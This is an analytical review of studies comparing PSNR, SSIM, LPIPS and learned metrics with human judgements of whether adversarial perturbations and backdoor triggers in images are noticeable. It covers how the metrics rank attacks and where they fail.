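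*Understanding SSIM* describes another scheme, which computes SSIM on brightness and on two colour components and weights the three scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. This does register a change of hue, but the total could still be 0.8 if SSIM fell to zero in both colour components.

### Small shifts and warps

A perturbation can also score badly when it is hard to see. For example, a picture 224 pixels wide might have a single vertical edge, dark (50) on the left and light (200) on the right. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes one column by 150 levels. The MSE is 150² / 224 ≈ 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 dB, which is 2 dB worse than noise of ±8 over the whole image. If the picture were 32 pixels wide, the same move would give a PSNR of 19.7 dB. Photographs contain many edges, and shifting the image moves all of them.

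Wang and Bovik made five versions of the Einstein photograph by shifting it slightly to the left or right, rotating it one way or the other, or shrinking it a little. These versions had PSNRs between 18.7 and 20.5 dB and SSIMs between 0.40 and 0.55, although the loss of perceived quality was negligible. The version with Gaussian noise scored better than all five on both measures.

SSIM can give an unnoticed shift a low score because its covariance term compares pixels at matching positions. When fine detail is misaligned, the two windows no longer vary together, even if they look alike. *Understanding SSIM* gives the extreme example of a checkerboard of single black and white pixels. Swapping the colours, which is the same as shifting the pattern by one pixel, gives a structure term of −0.996. Comparing the checkerboard with plain mid-grey gives an SSIM of 0.004. Depending on the screen and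 viewing distance, a person may not see either difference, because the eye blends the tiny squares into grey.

These effects probably explain some of WaNet's low SSIM on CIFAR-10. A warp changes some parts of an image more than others, because moving pixels within a flat area changes nothing. In the video comparison, WaNet's SSIM ranged from 0.842 in the worst window to 0.981 in the best. A low score for a warp is therefore weak evidence that viewers will notice it, and only tests with viewers can show whether they do.

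Wang and Bovik recommend complex wavelet SSIM (CW-SSIM) for images that have moved slightly. It splits each image into patterns of different sizes and orientations, and records a strength and a phase (roughly, a position) for each pattern. A small shift changes neighbouring phases by the same amount, and CW-SSIM ignores such uniform changes. On CW-SSIM, the shifted, rotated and shrunken photographs score between 0.916 and 0.933, compared with 0.814 for the noisy one and 0.603 for the blurred one.

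This tolerance suits some uses better than others. *Understanding SSIM* points out that game designers usually want edges exactly where they put them, so they would not want a metric that overlooks small movements. For attacks, it depends on whether the image only has to look ordinary or also has to pass for the original when the two are compared. A slightly rotated photograph looks ordinary on its own, but a viewer who flips between it and the original will probably notice the shift.

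### Optimising against a score

An attack that searches under a PSNR or SSIM limit looks for the most effective change the limit allows, which favours changes that the score undercounts. For example, a PSNR limit of 30 dB on a 224 × 224 image lets an attack move every value by 8 levels or move about 80 pixels by 200. If the concentrated change misleads the model more effectively, the attack can use it and still meet the limit.

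SSIM limits allow even larger changes. Suppose an attack replaces a 57 × 57 square in a 224 × 224 image with unrelated content. The square covers 6.5% of the image and touches at most 4,489 of the 45,796 windows. If SSIM fell to zero in all 4,489, the average would still be 0.902, above the minimum of 0.9 that Yue and colleagues set for their trigger.

An optimiser won't necessarily produce such a conspicuous change. Wang and Simoncelli searched for images on which the scores disagreed most, whereas an attack is optimised to mislead the model, and the result may be a faint pattern over the whole picture. Some of the scores' discounts are also harmless. SSIM penalises noise less in busy texture, where people also notice it less, so an attack that moves its changes into texture may become harder to see. The scores can mislead when they discount changes that viewers do notice, such as small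 patches and uniform tints.

This kind of selection may be why the *IU* triggers, trained against a loose PSNR limit, beat Univ on PSNR but not on SSIM or LPIPS. But the two attacks differ considerably in design, and other differences could also explain the result.

Also limiting how much each pixel value may change rules out some visible changes that score well. If no value may change by more than 8 levels, an attack cannot concentrate all its permitted change in a bright square. A faint tint or a faint regular pattern can still pass.

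Attack designers can also start from human vision instead of a score. In *BppAttack*, Wang, Zhai and Ma argue that pixel distances and SSIM do not align with the human visual system. They chose their trigger from earlier research reporting that people are insensitive to small reductions in colour depth, the number of shades available for each pixel. Coarser shades can leave unnatural-looking areas, so the attack adds dithering, which mixes nearby shades in a fine pattern that the eye blends. PSNR and SSIM count the dithering as error, so an attack tuned to either score would have a reason to leave it out.

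A metric may agree with people's ratings of existing images yet be a poor target for a search, because the search can produce kinds of distortion that those ratings didn't cover. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, warn that heavy use of the standard collections of rated images risks overfitting, so they compared metrics by using each as the objective for image-processing algorithms.

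### Averages that hide the worst images

Papers usually average the scores again, over a dataset. If 95% of the altered images have an SSIM of 0.99 and the other 5% have 0.60, the average is 0.97. If an attacker alters a tenth of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 250 images have the lower score, and a curator who comes across one of them may start looking for more.

Taking a minimum reliably helps only if it comes before the averaging. Li and colleagues averaged the score at each window position over the test set, then reported the lowest average. This exposed the white square because it was always in the same corner. If the square had appeared in a random window of each clip, every position would have averaged about 0.987, and the minimum would have been about the same as the mean. Finding the lowest window in each clip first would have exposed the square in either case.

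The image with the lowest PSNR in a dataset has the largest error, but the error may be easier to see in another image. In one of Wang and Bovik's photographs, the same noise looked severe on the face and negligible in textured areas. A few images with large smooth areas could therefore look far worse than the rest without having a lower PSNR.

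## Do people notice perturbations that score well?

People often notice perturbations even when the images have PSNR and SSIM scores that attack papers treat as evidence of imperceptibility. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 20 published attacks and asked viewers to judge the results. Viewers who saw the original alongside the altered image noticed the alteration 75.9% of the time on average. PSNR and SSIM predicted fairly well which attacks these viewers noticed most, but they were much less reliable for viewers who had no original for comparison.

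### Three viewing conditions

Ten of the 20 attacks make adversarial examples and ten plant backdoors. Some have more than one setting, which gives 23 versions in all. Liu and colleagues applied each version to six image datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, German traffic signs and three sets of digits. They made 1,000 altered images for each version on each dataset and scored them with 24 metrics, including PSNR and SSIM. For the viewing tests, they sent out 20-item questionnaires and received 1,526 responses containing 30,369 judgements.

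Some questionnaires showed each altered image beside its original and asked whether the two looked identical, a comparison available to a defender who owns the original data. Others showed three clean images from the same collection, followed by 20 single images to mark as benign or suspicious. This matches the situation of a defender who knows the kind of data but lacks the exact originals. The remaining questionnaires showed only the single images, as if the viewer had downloaded an unfamiliar dataset.

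Liu and colleagues also included clean images, so they could count false alarms as well as detections. In the side-by-side test, for example, a tenth of the pairs showed the same picture twice.

| What viewers could compare with | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| Three other clean images | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
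| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

A human detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because someone who flags every picture detects every attack. Viewers with no reference flagged more altered images than viewers who had seen clean samples, but the increase in their false alarms was twice as large. They were more suspicious and slightly worse at telling altered images from clean ones. Psychologists use an index called d′ to separate the ability to tell images apart from the tendency to flag them. A d′ of 0 means that viewers can't tell the difference, and it falls from about 2.3 to 1.5 to 1.2 down the table. Liu and colleagues say their results reject the claim that adversarial examples tend to escape novices who don't know the dataset. The detection rates alone support their conclusion, but the false alarms are evidence against it.

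False alarms also determine how useful an inspection is. Suppose 100 images in a dataset of 10,000 carry a trigger. At the rates in the table, a curator without the original images would flag 68 of them along with about 2,350 clean images, so fewer than 3% of the flagged images would be altered. A curator with the originals would flag 76 altered images and about 520 clean ones.

The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. MNIST-M images, which show digits on patches cut from photographs, look odd even when unmodified, and viewers with no reference flagged 48.8% of the clean ones. On ImageNet, viewers flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean images in all three conditions. A 50% detection rate would therefore be almost no evidence that viewers noticed the perturbations on MNIST-M, but substantial evidence on ImageNet.

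The same correction applies to a small test in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026). Eight participants viewed images one at a time, 50 clean and 50 from each of four attacks, and said whether each was original or modified. They judged clean images to be original in 91.5% of trials, DiffAttack images in 57.0%, and images from the other three attacks in only 11.5 to 19.2%. DiffAttack therefore falls well short of passing for clean, even though its rate is above the 50% that the paper gives as the chance level.

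### Where scores and viewers disagree

In *Hide and Seek*, PGD and BadNets had nearly the same average SSIM, 0.957 and 0.953, but they belong to groups that viewers noticed at very different rates. PGD is a standard attack that spreads faint noise over the image, and BadNets here adds a 4 × 4 black-and-white square in the corner. With the original alongside, viewers noticed noise-based adversarial examples 62.0% of the time and patch backdoors 92.7% of the time. With only other clean samples for comparison, the rates were 49.4% and 89.0%. PGD's own rate was probably above its group's average, since the group includes some much fainter attacks, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. SSIM reflects little of this gap because it is averaged over the whole image, including the untouched area around the patch. PSNR separated the two attacks more clearly, with 32.75 dB for PGD and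 25.21 dB for BadNets.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, had the best scores, with a PSNR of 44.32 dB and an SSIM of 0.996. Viewers comparing images with the originals noticed this attack and WaNet least. Liu and colleagues give detection rates of 28.5% for WaNet and 23.3% for Carlini-Wagner, but describe WaNet as the stealthiest in that test, so the two rates may be swapped. Both are far above the 5.2% for identical pictures. An average of 44 dB therefore did not make the changes invisible, perhaps because Carlini-Wagner has to alter some images much more than others.

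WaNet's PSNR was only 33.61 dB, almost 11 dB lower than Carlini-Wagner's, and five of the other versions scored higher. This fits PSNR's tendency to penalize a slight warp more than viewers do. WaNet ranked better on SSIM, where its score of 0.983 was third of the 23.

The largest disagreement involves an Instagram filter, one of the triggers designed to look natural.

| Images | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Flagged beside original | Flagged with other clean images shown | Flagged with no reference |
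|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet (warp) | 33.61 | 0.983 | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| TrojanNN (square patch) | 19.01 | 0.874 | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Instagram filter | 12.57 | 0.722 | 98.6% | 33–39% | 33–39% |
| Clean images | – | – | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

The filter's PSNR was the lowest of all 23 versions and corresponds to a typical change of about 60 levels per pixel value. Viewers almost always noticed the filter when they saw the image beside the original. Without the original, they flagged it only 33 to 39% of the time, and viewers with no reference at all also flagged 23.7% of clean images. The square patch scores higher than the filter on both PSNR and SSIM, but viewers flagged it almost every time in all three conditions. For a defender without the originals, both scores therefore wrongly rank the patch as stealthier than the filter.

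Other researchers have found similar results with edits that change a picture substantially but plausibly. In *SemanticAdv* (2019), 77 participants saw an original and an altered image for two seconds and chose the one that looked more reasonable. They picked the altered image in 39.1% of trials when the attack edited attributes of the subject, and in 30.3% when it added Carlini-Wagner noise. Equal preference would give 50%. The noise may have been stronger than in *Hide and Seek*, because its strength depends on how hard the target is to fool.

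In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, saw pairs of images, one real and one altered, for three seconds each and chose the one that looked realistic. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time when the attack had changed colours and 43.3% when it had changed textures. These figures suggest that the edits pass for real photographs, but careless answers would also produce a result near 50%. The study discarded workers who finished in under 30 seconds, which reduces this risk. However, when Liu and colleagues piloted their side-by-side test on Mechanical Turk with 200 questionnaires, workers marked about half the pairs as different whether the two pictures were identical or completely unlike. Liu and colleagues then recruited students instead. A result near 50% is more convincing when the same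 viewers also detect some obvious fakes.

### How well the scores rank attacks

To compare scores with viewers across all the attacks, Liu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It takes the rank of each attack on a metric and its rank by human detection rate. If d is the difference between the two ranks and n is the number of attacks, then, provided there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

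The result is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Viewers should notice an attack less often when its images are closer to the originals, so the result should be near −1 for PSNR and SSIM, which rise as images get closer, and near 1 for LPIPS, which falls.

| Attacks and viewing condition | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, original alongside | −0.82 | −0.77 | 0.78 |
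| All attacks, other clean images shown | −0.59 | −0.58 | 0.64 |
| All attacks, no reference | −0.48 | −0.50 | 0.59 |
| Noise attacks, other clean images shown | −0.80 | −0.77 | 0.81 |
| Noise attacks, no reference | −0.75 | −0.70 | 0.75 |

If 23 attacks are ranked from highest to lowest PSNR and again from lowest to highest detection rate, a correlation of −0.82 means that an attack's two ranks typically differ by about four places. At −0.48 they typically differ by about seven places, and if the two rankings were unrelated they would differ by about nine.

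The side-by-side result is good evidence for the scores. PSNR, one of the simplest of the 24 metrics, was among the three that agreed best with viewers. Its small lead over SSIM means little because so few attacks were tested.

Within the 12 noise attacks, PSNR and SSIM predict detection well even for viewers who don't see the original. These attacks do much the same kind of damage and differ mainly in how much, which is what the scores measure. The correlations for these viewers fall when the comparison also includes filters, warps and patches. Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations within the patch attacks and within the attacks that transform the whole image.

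Even the strong correlations are a best case, because they are calculated across whole attacks and not single images. Each attack's score is an average over thousands of pictures, and its detection rate is an average over hundreds of judgements, which hides the differences between pictures. The attacks also range from 12.57 to 44.32 dB, which makes them easier to rank. Readers usually want to compare attacks with much closer scores. Six of the noise-based attacks in the study score between 30.4 and 32.8 dB, and a high correlation over the whole range does not show that PSNR can rank those six by detection rate.

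A metric can rank attacks well without showing how high a score must be before people stop noticing. When viewers in the study saw each altered version beside the original, they noticed 17 of the 23 versions more than 70% of the time, and 11 of them more than 85%. Liu and colleagues conclude that noise with a budget of 8 out of 255 is too strong to escape notice. The standard attacks they ran with that budget had PSNRs of about 30 to 33 dB and SSIMs of 0.93 to 0.96. The *IU* triggers that Lin and colleagues called imperceptible scored lower on both metrics at their standard setting. *Hide and Seek* did not include those triggers. They may be harder to see than ordinary noise, but their scores alone are not evidence of that.

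Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on the original image. Each attack's scores followed much the same pattern in all six collections, but detection rates differed. Noise and small patches were harder to notice in ImageNet photographs, which are larger and full of detail. Most attacks on synthetic digits with clean backgrounds looked suspicious, whatever the perturbation. The display may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues shrank the ImageNet pictures to 200 × 200 pixels, which softens fine noise, and enlarged the small images to four times their size, which makes each altered pixel easier to see.

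### Agreement within one kind of trigger

Work on event cameras shows a similar split. *Sneaky Spikes* (Abad, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) tested backdoor triggers on recordings of hand gestures. The researchers showed 25 participants sets of four images, three clean and one with a trigger, and asked which was compromised, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

On average, 50.6% of participants found a square trigger that stayed in one place, and 73.3% found one that moved from frame to frame. When an algorithm chose the square's position and colour, 84% found it. When the trigger was a perturbation that a neural network generated separately for each frame, 96% found it at a strength limit of 0.1 and 4% at a limit of 0.01.

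Abad and colleagues report that these results were consistent with SSIM, which is true for triggers of the same kind. Raising the strength limit lowered SSIM and made the generated trigger easier to find. Squares in quiet parts of the picture had a lower SSIM than squares in busy parts, and participants found them more easily. But SSIM did not match visibility across different kinds of trigger. Abad and colleagues show a static square and a generated perturbation that have similar SSIM, though only the square is plainly visible. They conclude that event-camera data needs more robust metrics.

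The 4% figure matches one correct answer from 25 participants, while guessing would have produced about six. If each participant judged the trigger once, a result that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so something may have drawn participants towards one of the clean images. The result still supports the claim that they couldn't see the trigger, but it comes from very few judgements.

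### Attacks with the same budget

Many papers assume that a perturbation within the budget is stealthy, and compare attacks only by success rate. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on ImageNet photographs in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*. They used 23 transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation on one model to fool another, and PGD as a baseline, all with a budget of 16 out of 255.

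Under that budget, the attacks' PSNR ranged from 24.20 dB, barely above the 24.05 dB minimum that the budget allows, to 28.11 dB for PGD. Their SSIM ranged from 0.537 for BIA to 0.751 for RFA. Zhao and colleagues also ran the attacks with half the budget, which raised BIA's SSIM to 0.751, the same as RFA's with the full budget.

Ten graduate students then compared 3,000 pairs of altered images and said which had the higher visual quality, or that the two were similar. They rated generative attacks, in which a trained network produces the perturbation, as the least stealthy. These attacks had PSNRs between 24.20 and 25.81 dB, near the bottom of the range, so their ratings broadly matched PSNR. The evidence is limited because all 3,000 pairs came from ten photographs, and because the students judged visual quality rather than whether the perturbations were visible.

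RFA had the second-lowest PSNR of all the attacks (24.54 dB) but the highest SSIM, the largest difference between the two rankings for any attack. Zhao and colleagues think this is because its perturbations are smooth and leave the image's structure largely intact. An author who reported only one score could therefore present RFA as either one of the most visible attacks or one of the least.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth may be at odds with transferability, since nearly all the attacks scored worse than PGD on stealth and the most transferable ones tended to score worst. But an attack called DI is a clear exception in their results. It fooled one target model with 99.0% of its images, against 79.6% for PGD, while its PSNR was only 0.1 dB lower and its SSIM 0.001 lower. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial examples on people, found no consistent relationship,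 for most attacks, between how many models an image fools and how often people notice it. A high success rate, like a small budget, is therefore poor evidence of whether people will notice an attack.

### Who the viewers were

For *Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues chose senior and graduate computer-science students at their institutions as viewers because they resemble the system administrators and machine-learning users who would inspect images in practice. The questionnaires directly asked the students to look for differences or suspicious images, so they probably noticed more than someone browsing a dataset for another purpose would. But they worked fast, taking a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs, or under five seconds a pair, and 66 seconds for 20 single images with clean samples shown. A patient examiner who magnified the pictures, or switched between the altered image and the original,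 would presumably find more.

The absolute detection rates could therefore be too high or too low for a particular real inspection. The ranking of the attacks is probably more reliable, since detection rates with and without the clean samples had a rank correlation of 0.97, although both groups of viewers came from the same pool of students.

Testing images on people is also expensive. *SCOOTER* estimates that new annotations cost about $293 per attack, and an author who changes the attack's settings has to pay again.

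## How closely do the scores follow human ratings, and do other metrics do better?

PSNR and SSIM follow human ratings closely when the altered images all contain similar noise at different strengths. They do worse when the images also include warps, altered blocks and isolated pixels. Some learned metrics agree with viewers much better, but mostly on the kinds of attack in their training data. *Hide and Seek* found rank correlations of about 0.8 between the scores and human judgments in side-by-side viewing, using results averaged over each attack. Rating studies usually test the scores on single images, which is harder.

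### From grades to a correlation

In a rating study, observers compare each altered image with its original and grade the difference. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, ran six attacks at five strengths each on 12 ImageNet photographs, which gave 360 altered images. Eighteen observers viewed each pair side by side in a controlled room and knew which image was the original. They graded the altered one from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). If observer i gives image j the grade sᵢⱼ, the mean opinion score (MOS) over N observers is:

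MOSⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ

To test a metric, researchers compute its score for every image and correlate the scores with the MOS values. Unlike Spearman's rank correlation, Pearson's correlation compares the values themselves and reaches 1 only if they lie on a straight line. PSNR, which is measured in decibels, does not necessarily rise in a straight line with MOS, so Fezza and colleagues first fitted an S-shaped curve to convert each metric's scores into predicted MOS values, then computed Pearson's correlation between the predicted and actual values.

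PSNR came second among the 15 image metrics tested, with correlations of 0.962 (Pearson) and 0.958 (Spearman). SSIM reached 0.936 and 0.939. The best was Most Apparent Distortion (MAD, unrelated to the MAD competition), with 0.977 and 0.973. PSNR's typical error in predicting the MOS was 0.36 of a grade, and SSIM's was 0.42.

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable for adversarial examples and should be replaced by image metrics, because those metrics include features of human vision. Their results only partly support this. PSNR has no model of vision, yet it beat 13 of the other 14 metrics. It also had the same Spearman correlation as the ℓ2 norm, as it must when every image is the same size. The norm that did badly was the largest change to any pixel value, with a correlation of 0.645. A perturbation budget, epsilon, limits this change, so epsilon is a much poorer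 guide to visibility than PSNR.

The study's design favoured high correlations because all six attacks add noise computed from the model's gradients, at strengths from imperceptible to severe. In *Visual Quality Assessment of Adversarially Attacked Images*, Mezher, Deng and Karam (2022) built a second database of human ratings, STAAQ, because they saw no clear consensus on which metrics suit adversarial images.

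### Grading changes that observers can't see

The largest of these studies is *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Hide and Seek*). They object that the five-grade scale gives every imperceptible change the same grade, although attackers increasingly want to compare attacks within that grade. They also point out that the two earlier databases covered only one or two types of attack.

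Their own database has 10,586 pairs of clean and altered images. They applied 12 attacks to 400 photographs of 512 × 512 pixels, including some attacks that change blocks, scattered pixels or the positions of pixels. They kept only the altered images that fooled the Inception-V3 classifier. Sixty observers were split into four groups of 15, and each group graded the altered versions of 100 photographs.

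An observer first looked at a pair for five seconds. If the difference was visible, the observer gave a score below 80 for how annoying it was, in four bands from "very annoying" (below 20) to "perceptible, but not annoying" (60 to 80). If no difference was visible, the observer opened a grey map of the pixel differences, amplified 5 times, and raised the amplification in steps to 20 times. A change that showed at 5 times scored 80, and one that stayed hidden at 20 times scored 100. Dividing the scores by 100 and averaging them gave a MOS between 0 and 1.

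A MOS above 0.8 therefore mostly reflects the size of the pixel differences rather than how the altered image looks, which probably makes PSNR agree better with the ratings. The averages also include fewer grades than the design suggests, because Liu and colleagues discarded any grade outside the 95% confidence interval of the mean. With 15 observers, that interval extends only half a standard deviation to each side, so the rule would drop about 60% of the grades if they were normally distributed.

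For one pair of images, PSNR ranked two attacks in the opposite order from human ratings. FGSM, a standard noise attack, scored 28.35 dB and a MOS of 0.33. GUAP, run in a mode that moves pixels, scored a lower 27.36 dB but a higher MOS of 0.58, because PSNR penalizes small displacements. Neither image was stealthy, since a MOS of 0.33 falls in the "annoying" band and 0.58 in the "slightly annoying" band. Yet both PSNRs lie within the 26 to 34 dB range that Lin and colleagues took from earlier invisible backdoors.

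Most of the images whose changes observers could hardly see came from the Carlini-Wagner attack or from FGSM, mainly at FGSM's weakest setting. That setting changes each pixel value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 1.3 out of 255), which keeps PSNR at or above 46 dB.

The table compares the correlations with those from the earlier study. A2SM is a metric that Liu and colleagues trained on their own ratings.

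| Metric | Fezza and colleagues, Pearson | Fezza and colleagues, Spearman | Liu and colleagues, Pearson | Liu and colleagues, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.818 | 0.868 |
| ℓ2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| Largest change | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.292 | 0.657 |
| A2SM | – | – | 0.984 | 0.978 |

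PSNR and SSIM both followed human ratings less closely on the more varied collection, and SSIM declined more. With PSNR's Spearman correlation of 0.885, an image's rank by PSNR typically differs from its rank by MOS by about 14% of the length of the list. The difference is about 17% for SSIM and about 6% for A2SM. It would be 41% if the rankings were unrelated.

The Pearson figures are harder to compare between the studies because Liu and colleagues only rescaled the scores and describe no curve fitting. PSNR and the ℓ2 norm rank the images identically, but their Pearson correlations are 0.879 and 0.741, only because PSNR uses a logarithmic scale. A2SM has an advantage in Pearson correlation because it was trained to output the MOS itself.

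Complex wavelet SSIM, which Wang and Bovik recommend for slightly shifted images, had a Spearman correlation of only 0.615 on this database. Its tolerance of small shifts evidently did not help on a collection whose distortions are largely noise.

### How much of the improvement comes from training

A2SM passes both images through two neural networks and uses the differences between the images' features to predict a score for each patch. It then averages the patch scores, giving more weight to patches that are strongly altered or contain important content. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the model's accuracy to this weighting, which imitates human attention, but the model still reached 0.973 and 0.970 without the two modules that estimate a patch's importance.

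Most of the gain seems to come from training on ratings of the same attacks. Liu and colleagues split the database by original photograph, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so A2SM can't do well on the test set by memorising photographs. But the same 12 attacks appear in both the training and test images. The correlation of 0.978 therefore shows that A2SM can rate familiar attacks on new photographs, but not how well it would rate a new attack.

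Two other results suggest that A2SM would do considerably worse on other attacks. A version trained on TID2013, a collection of ordinary image distortions, had correlations of only 0.873 and 0.875 on the adversarial images, slightly below PSNR's. The correlations for AHIQ, an earlier learned metric, were only 0.453 and 0.457 with its published weights, but 0.976 and 0.972 after training on the new ratings. PSNR and SSIM had no such training, so their results are a better indication of how they would perform on other attacks.

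These comparisons are not quite the same as holding out one attack, because ordinary distortions may differ from a new attack more than the 12 attacks differ from each other. A2SM might also transfer well to other classifiers. Liu and colleagues show examples in which the choice of attack affects a perturbation's pattern much more than the choice of model does.

### When a change first becomes noticeable

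Correlations show whether a metric ranks images well, but a claim of imperceptibility needs a threshold. Sen, Zhu and colleagues tested whether any threshold could work in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). They reasoned that if a metric matches human vision, all images that are just noticeably different from the same original should have the same score.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time, stopping when they first noticed a difference. They did this for ten perturbations of each photograph. Two came from standard attacks, and the other eight moved chosen values towards mid-grey.

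The median results convert directly to PSNR:

| Photograph | Perturbation | PSNR when first noticed (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels | 48.0 |
| Panda | Central square, 101 × 101 pixels | 42.0 |
| Panda | Whole image | 28.6 |
| Macaw | PGD attack | 42.0 |
| Macaw | Whole image | 29.5 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 46.5 |
| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 42.0 |

The PSNR at which people first noticed a change to the panda varied by almost 20 dB. A threshold of 42 dB would therefore accept scattered dots that the typical participant already noticed, and reject changes to the whole image that were still invisible. The two cat perturbations alter the same number of values, but participants noticed the one around the eyes at a lower strength (37 levels, compared with 62 for the other). A norm that depends only on the sizes of the changes cannot account for this difference.

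The PGD result also shows how much the viewing method matters. Wang and Simoncelli's viewers could not choose between two distorted versions of a picture at about 42 dB. Participants in this study noticed PGD noise at that level, probably because each stronger version replaced the last on screen, which makes small changes easy to notice.

SSIM failed the test too. On the panda, participants noticed the FGSM attack and the change to the whole image at clearly different SSIM values. A distance between features in the last hidden layer of Inception-V3 did even worse. On the macaw, its median was 13.6 when participants noticed PGD but 1.8 when they noticed scattered red dots. PGD had computed its noise to disturb that same network, which makes the gap less surprising.

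The pixel 3-norm, which cubes each difference before adding them up, was the most consistent measure, but it still varied significantly. It gives large changes more weight than PSNR does, which may help it with small bright patches. The study used only three photographs and mostly artificial perturbations, so it is better evidence against a universal threshold than in favour of the 3-norm.

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) found a similar mismatch between attacks on face recognition in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. They showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers one face at a time and asked whether it had been digitally altered. Eleven workers judged each image, and the majority answer counted. The tests covered four attacks at several strengths, with 100 images in each test.

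At an ℓ2 budget of 20, the Bandits attack had a structural dissimilarity (DSSIM, which rises as SSIM falls) of 0.033. The majority was right for 54% of images, close to guessing. The Square attack, which changes rectangular blocks, had the same DSSIM at a budget of 12, but the majority was right for 71%. Some of that gap may be chance, because the figure for Square fell to 60% at a budget of 14 before rising to 95% at 16.

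Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues found that DSSIM rose almost linearly with the size of the perturbation, and suggest that reporting both may be futile. Their data support this, since the rank correlation with human accuracy across the 24 settings they list is 0.76 for DSSIM and 0.77 for the ℓ2 norm. They also conclude that the two measures fail to capture perceptibility because their relationship with human accuracy isn't linear. That standard seems too strict, since a metric can rank attacks correctly without a linear relationship, and a rank correlation of 0.76 is fairly strong.

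### What LPIPS compares

LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to two images. Each layer of an image classifier produces a grid of positions, with a list of activations at each one. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers respond to larger patterns. To compute LPIPS, a program passes both images through the same network and scales the list at each position to length 1. It then divides by the square root of the number of positions, so that a layer with a large grid doesn't dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector φ. In the version that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used, the distance between images x and y is:

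d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂

The original LPIPS also multiplies the activations by weights learned from human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out because the distance matched human vision well without them in the original work.

LPIPS values depend on the network used to compute them. Each layer adds a vector of length 1, so the largest possible distance grows with the number of layers, and different networks respond to different features. A threshold such as the 0.5 that Abad and colleagues used means little unless the paper names the network and the version of LPIPS.

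Laidlaw and colleagues tested the metric on seven types of attack, including warps, colour changes and changes to JPEG data, each at three strengths. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other image for a second, and said whether the two images were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, and marked only 4.1% of identical pairs as different.

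When LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier, an attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of image pairs that workers called different. ResNet-50, a more modern network, did slightly worse. Laidlaw and colleagues also chart SSIM and the ℓ2 norm. In their main text they give no correlation for either, but they report that LPIPS did better than the ℓ2 norm even with an untrained network.

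This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare attacks that alter images in different ways, the task at which PSNR is weakest. However, the correlation uses per-attack averages, so it is not directly comparable with the per-image correlations in the rating studies. The attacks also targeted classifiers hardened against them, and perturbations made to fool ordinary classifiers may look different.

Other results show a smaller or less consistent advantage. In *Hide and Seek*, LPIPS did slightly worse than PSNR when viewers had the original and better when they didn't. Liu and colleagues mention a pretrained LPIPS but report results for it only on ordinary image collections, not on adversarial images. On TID2013, the Spearman correlation between LPIPS and human ratings was 0.670, below both PSNR (0.687) and SSIM (0.727). On PIPAL, which includes the output of image-restoration programs, it was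 0.843, against 0.255 for PSNR and 0.340 for SSIM.

### Using a metric to limit an attack

An attack can exploit a learned metric just as it can exploit PSNR or SSIM. Liu and colleagues took images already altered by FGSM and added a second perturbation of at most 1.3 levels out of 255, designed to raise the score predicted by A2SM. The score rose by an average of 0.09 to 0.20, depending on the strength of the first attack, and by 0.30 at most. Each band on the visible part of the scale is 0.2 wide, so A2SM could rate an "annoying" image as only "slightly annoying" although it looked no better.

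LPIPS tracked perceptibility well across the seven attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues showed to workers, even though two of them searched for the most effective perturbation within an LPIPS limit. This was a milder test than SSIM faced in the MAD competition, because those two attacks searched for changes that would fool a classifier, not for visible changes that LPIPS would miss.

Liu and colleagues recommend using traditional metrics to create adversarial examples and learned metrics to evaluate them. This way, the attack has not already exploited the metric used to evaluate it, although someone who knows which metric will be used could still optimise against it.

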